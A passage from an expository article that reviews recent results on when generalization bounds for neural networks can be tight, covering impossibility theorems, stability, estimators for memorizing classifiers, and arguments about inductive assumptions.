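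A bound can also be tight if it comes with assumptions. Gastpar and colleagues suggest that a theorem could either name the data distributions for which it should be tight or assume something about the algorithm that prevents it from learning the troublesome families. Their example is the PAC-Bayes bound that Dziugaite and Roy computed for MNIST. Its low value depends on an unstated assumption, for instance that SGD finds a flat minimum near its starting weights on these data, which might be false on other data.

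Their similar example for margins has points spread evenly over a sphere, labelled by which side of a plane through the centre they lie on, and an algorithm that prefers exactly that plane. The algorithm makes no errors, but some training points lie very close to the plane, so the margin is near zero and the margin bound is large. A margin bound makes sense only for data with well-separated classes.

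#### The authors' caveat

Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems can be interpreted in other ways. Their definition of over-parameterization may not fit the cases people care about. The theorems may not cover some published bounds because of how those bounds depend on the algorithm or the data. Uniform tightness may also be unimportant, because one can often tell from a trained network whether a bound is tight.

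The last objection is the most convincing. If a valid bound gives 1.6%, as the best MNIST certificate did, the true error lies between 0 and 1.6%, so the bound is tight there without any assumption about handwritten digits. The theorems only imply that no bound can give a small value every time the error is small. That is a good reason to stop looking for one formula that works everywhere, but not to distrust a small value from a valid bound.

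### Which algorithms allow tight bounds

In *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2025) study when accurate estimates are possible, requiring accuracy only on average over a fixed collection of distributions instead of for every distribution. The negative results still hold under this weaker requirement. For a class with large VC dimension $d$ and at most $\sqrt d/10$ examples, there is a family of functions such that, for any algorithm biased toward that family, every estimator is off by at least 25 percentage points with probability at least one sixth.

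The theorem applies only when the training set is very small relative to the VC dimension $d$. With a VC dimension of a million, it covers training sets of up to 100 examples, and covering 50,000 examples would require a VC dimension of 250 billion. In their conference slides, the researchers list training set sizes between $\sqrt d$ and $d$ as an open question.

They also prove that an algorithm does have a tight bound if its loss barely changes when several training examples are removed. One can then set those examples aside, train on the rest, and use the error on the removed examples as the estimate for the network trained on everything, though this is a form of held-out test. Ordinary image classifiers may well be stable enough for this. In Nagarajan and Kolter's MNIST experiment, the test error fell as $m^{-0.43}$, so removing 1% of the data would raise it by only about 0.4% of its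 value.

In *Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation*, Chakraborty, Luo and Barber (2026) prove limits on how accurate an estimate can be if the procedure must also be stable. They point out that an algorithm with a constant output is perfectly stable but statistically meaningless.

#### Estimating the error of a memorizer

Feldman, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events*, treat estimating a learned classifier's error as a case of estimating the probability of an event that the sample helped define. They consider a predictor that combines a simple base classifier with a list of memorized exceptions. Its training error is always zero, regardless of how well it performs. Their estimator is the fraction of training examples that occur only once in the sample and that the base classifier gets wrong.

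Suppose a spam filter has 10,000 training messages. Its base classifier gets 600 wrong, of which 500 are unique and 100 are copies of a few common messages. The filter memorizes all 600, so it will classify the common messages correctly when they return. The share of unique ones, 500/10,000 or 5%, estimates how often it will meet a new message that the base classifier gets wrong. Feldman and colleagues prove that this estimate of the filter's error is accurate for any distribution if the VC dimension of the base classifier is small compared with the sample. Fitting the training data perfectly therefore doesn't by itself prevent accurate estimation.

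Their simplest impossibility result needs no learning theory. Ten people answer 1,025 yes-or-no questions. Everyone in the population would answer yes to one particular question, and answers to the others are coin tosses. Someone picks the question with the most yes answers and wants to estimate the share of the population that would answer yes to it. There is about a 37% chance that exactly one of the coin-toss questions also got ten yeses. The true share for the chosen question is then either 100% or 50%, and it is impossible to tell which from the ten answers.

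#### Where the assumptions come from

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) argue in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that if a tight bound needs assumptions, data alone cannot justify them. They consider functions that turn integers from 0 to 18 into integers from 0 to 18. Suppose a function returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these three examples, and each of the 19 possible answers for 0 occurs equally often among them, so the examples alone give no reason to prefer 0, the answer most people would guess. Experience with earlier problems doesn't help, because data alone also cannot justify the assumption that the next problem will resemble earlier ones.

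Ebtekar and colleagues count the theorems of Gastpar and colleagues among the "meaningful negative results" on whether existing explanations apply to real networks, and they also list positive evidence. They propose preferring functions that short computer programs can compute, given everything the learner already has access to. This is the kind of assumption the theorems require, but nobody can compute its ideal version, so it doesn't yet provide a number for any particular network.
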